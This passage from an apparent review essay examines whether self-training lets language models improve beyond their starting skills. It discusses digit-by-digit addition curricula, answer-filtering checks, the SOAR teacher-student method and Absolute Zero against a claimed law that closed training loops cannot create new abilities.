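The model then trains to give the remaining answers quickly. Once it has learned sums of that length, it moves on to sums with one more digit. Without the checks, small errors in one round become training data for the next and multiply, which Zhang and Parkes call error avalanching.

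The final model added numbers of up to 29 digits with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, without writing out any steps. Accuracy was 88 percent at 30 digits, 52 percent at 32, and zero at 35 and above. Self-training had ended after 28 digits because too many errors had built up. These results come from one main run, though a smaller model also improved from 8 digits to 24.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other tasks. They trained small networks from scratch on solved examples, then had them answer slightly harder problems each round and train on their own answers.

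| Task | Solved examples up to | Reached | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | 120 digits | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and agreement |
| Paths through a maze | 9 steps | 30 steps | Agreement |

Addition written with the last digit first needed no check. Each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry, so a network that handles 16 digits also handles 17 almost perfectly. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. If each round had kept only 99 percent of the previous round's accuracy, 43 percent of the initial accuracy would have remained, but the network was still almost perfect at 100 digits.

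On the last three tasks in the table, training without a check failed. The researchers had noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so for ordinary addition and multiplication they discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. For multiplication, they also trained five networks separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On five-digit by six-digit problems, this raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31 to 93 percent, because the networks rarely made the same mistake. In Jain's experiment, however, choosing the most common answer did not solve the selection problem, because the models' answers to the competition problems varied too much.

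Tan and colleagues would consider their law refuted if a model used material it wrote itself to improve measurably at a skill absent from its attempts. Both experiments come close to meeting this condition. The models wrote the training answers, and they improved on sums far longer than any solved example they had seen.

In each round, the model could already solve most problems of the next length, so the round only amplified an existing ability. But the gains accumulated over the rounds, taking one model from 6 digits to 29 and another from 16 to 100. The law therefore describes a single round but fails for the whole run, because the first model's abilities did not limit what the last one could do.

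Neither study sampled its starting model thousands of times on the longest sums, so neither measured whether the model could already solve them occasionally. In practice, it probably couldn't. If it got each column right half the time, it would solve a 29-digit sum about once in 500 million attempts and a 100-digit sum about once in 10^30.

People also helped by choosing the order of the problems and designing the checks. The rule that a + b equals b + a is knowledge about addition, though it provides much less information than a set of solved sums. By the strict definition it is not an import either, since it follows from the rules of arithmetic. But the need for an ordering and a check limits how widely the method applies, because few subjects have such a clear scale of difficulty or such a simple consistency check.

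### Problems a model writes for itself

Models can also learn to choose their own easier problems. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, a model that had never solved a path-finding task learned it after the researchers added easier versions. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can write such easier problems itself. In their method, SOAR, one copy of a model (the teacher) writes practice problems, and another copy (the student) trains on them. The teacher earns a reward when the student gets better at a set of real, hard problems.

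The hard problems in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* come from the most difficult parts of mathematics benchmarks, and the model had failed all 128 attempts at them before training. The results suggest that a model can write useful stepping stones for problems it cannot solve. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that this offers a way past a plateau without more curated data.

This is direct evidence against Tan and colleagues' premise that a model cannot write its own lessons for a skill it has never shown. Writing a helpful easier problem can require different knowledge from solving the hard one. For example, a student who cannot prove a theorem may still think of trying a special case first.

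However, SOAR does not fully meet the refutation condition. After 128 failures, the success rate on a problem could still be as high as 2.3 percent, so some of the skills may have been rare instead of absent. The teacher's reward also depends on whether the student solves the hard problems correctly, so somebody has to supply the correct answers or a way to check the student's. The teacher uses these to learn which practice problems helped, but they don't show either copy how to solve anything. Tan and colleagues could still count them as an import. Under the strict definition they are not an import, because a mathematics problem already determines its answer.

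Qi and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, a 2025 training method in which a model invents programming tasks and solves them, without using any problems written by people. A code executor, which is software that runs programs, checks that each task is valid and each answer is correct. Because the model does not have to judge itself, the method cannot show whether it could.

Strictly speaking, the executor's output is not outside data, so Absolute Zero resembles AlphaZero, which also practiced against fixed rules. Qi and colleagues tested two published Absolute Zero models on a set of hard mathematics problems. The models scored 33 and 40 percent, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 50 percent. The Absolute Zero models started from versions without instruction tuning. Qi and colleagues do not report scores for those versions, so the comparison does not show how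 much the method added.

### A hidden rule

The strongest result against closed loops is the hidden-mechanism experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, where self-training did not improve accuracy and an independent verifier brought it close to perfect. How widely this result applies depends on whether the system's data were enough to identify the mechanism. If the data fit several mechanisms, self-training could not have revealed the real one, and the result would also apply to other facts that can't be worked out from the data, such as what a particular user wants. If the data fit only one mechanism, a more thorough search might have found it, and the result would show only that this loop did not.

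The experiment also compares two extremes, a loop with no independent check and a loop with a very good one. Many self-improving models fall in between, because their judgments are better than chance and can improve with training. Solved 6-digit sums also show a model how to carry, so the rule for adding longer numbers isn't hidden from it.
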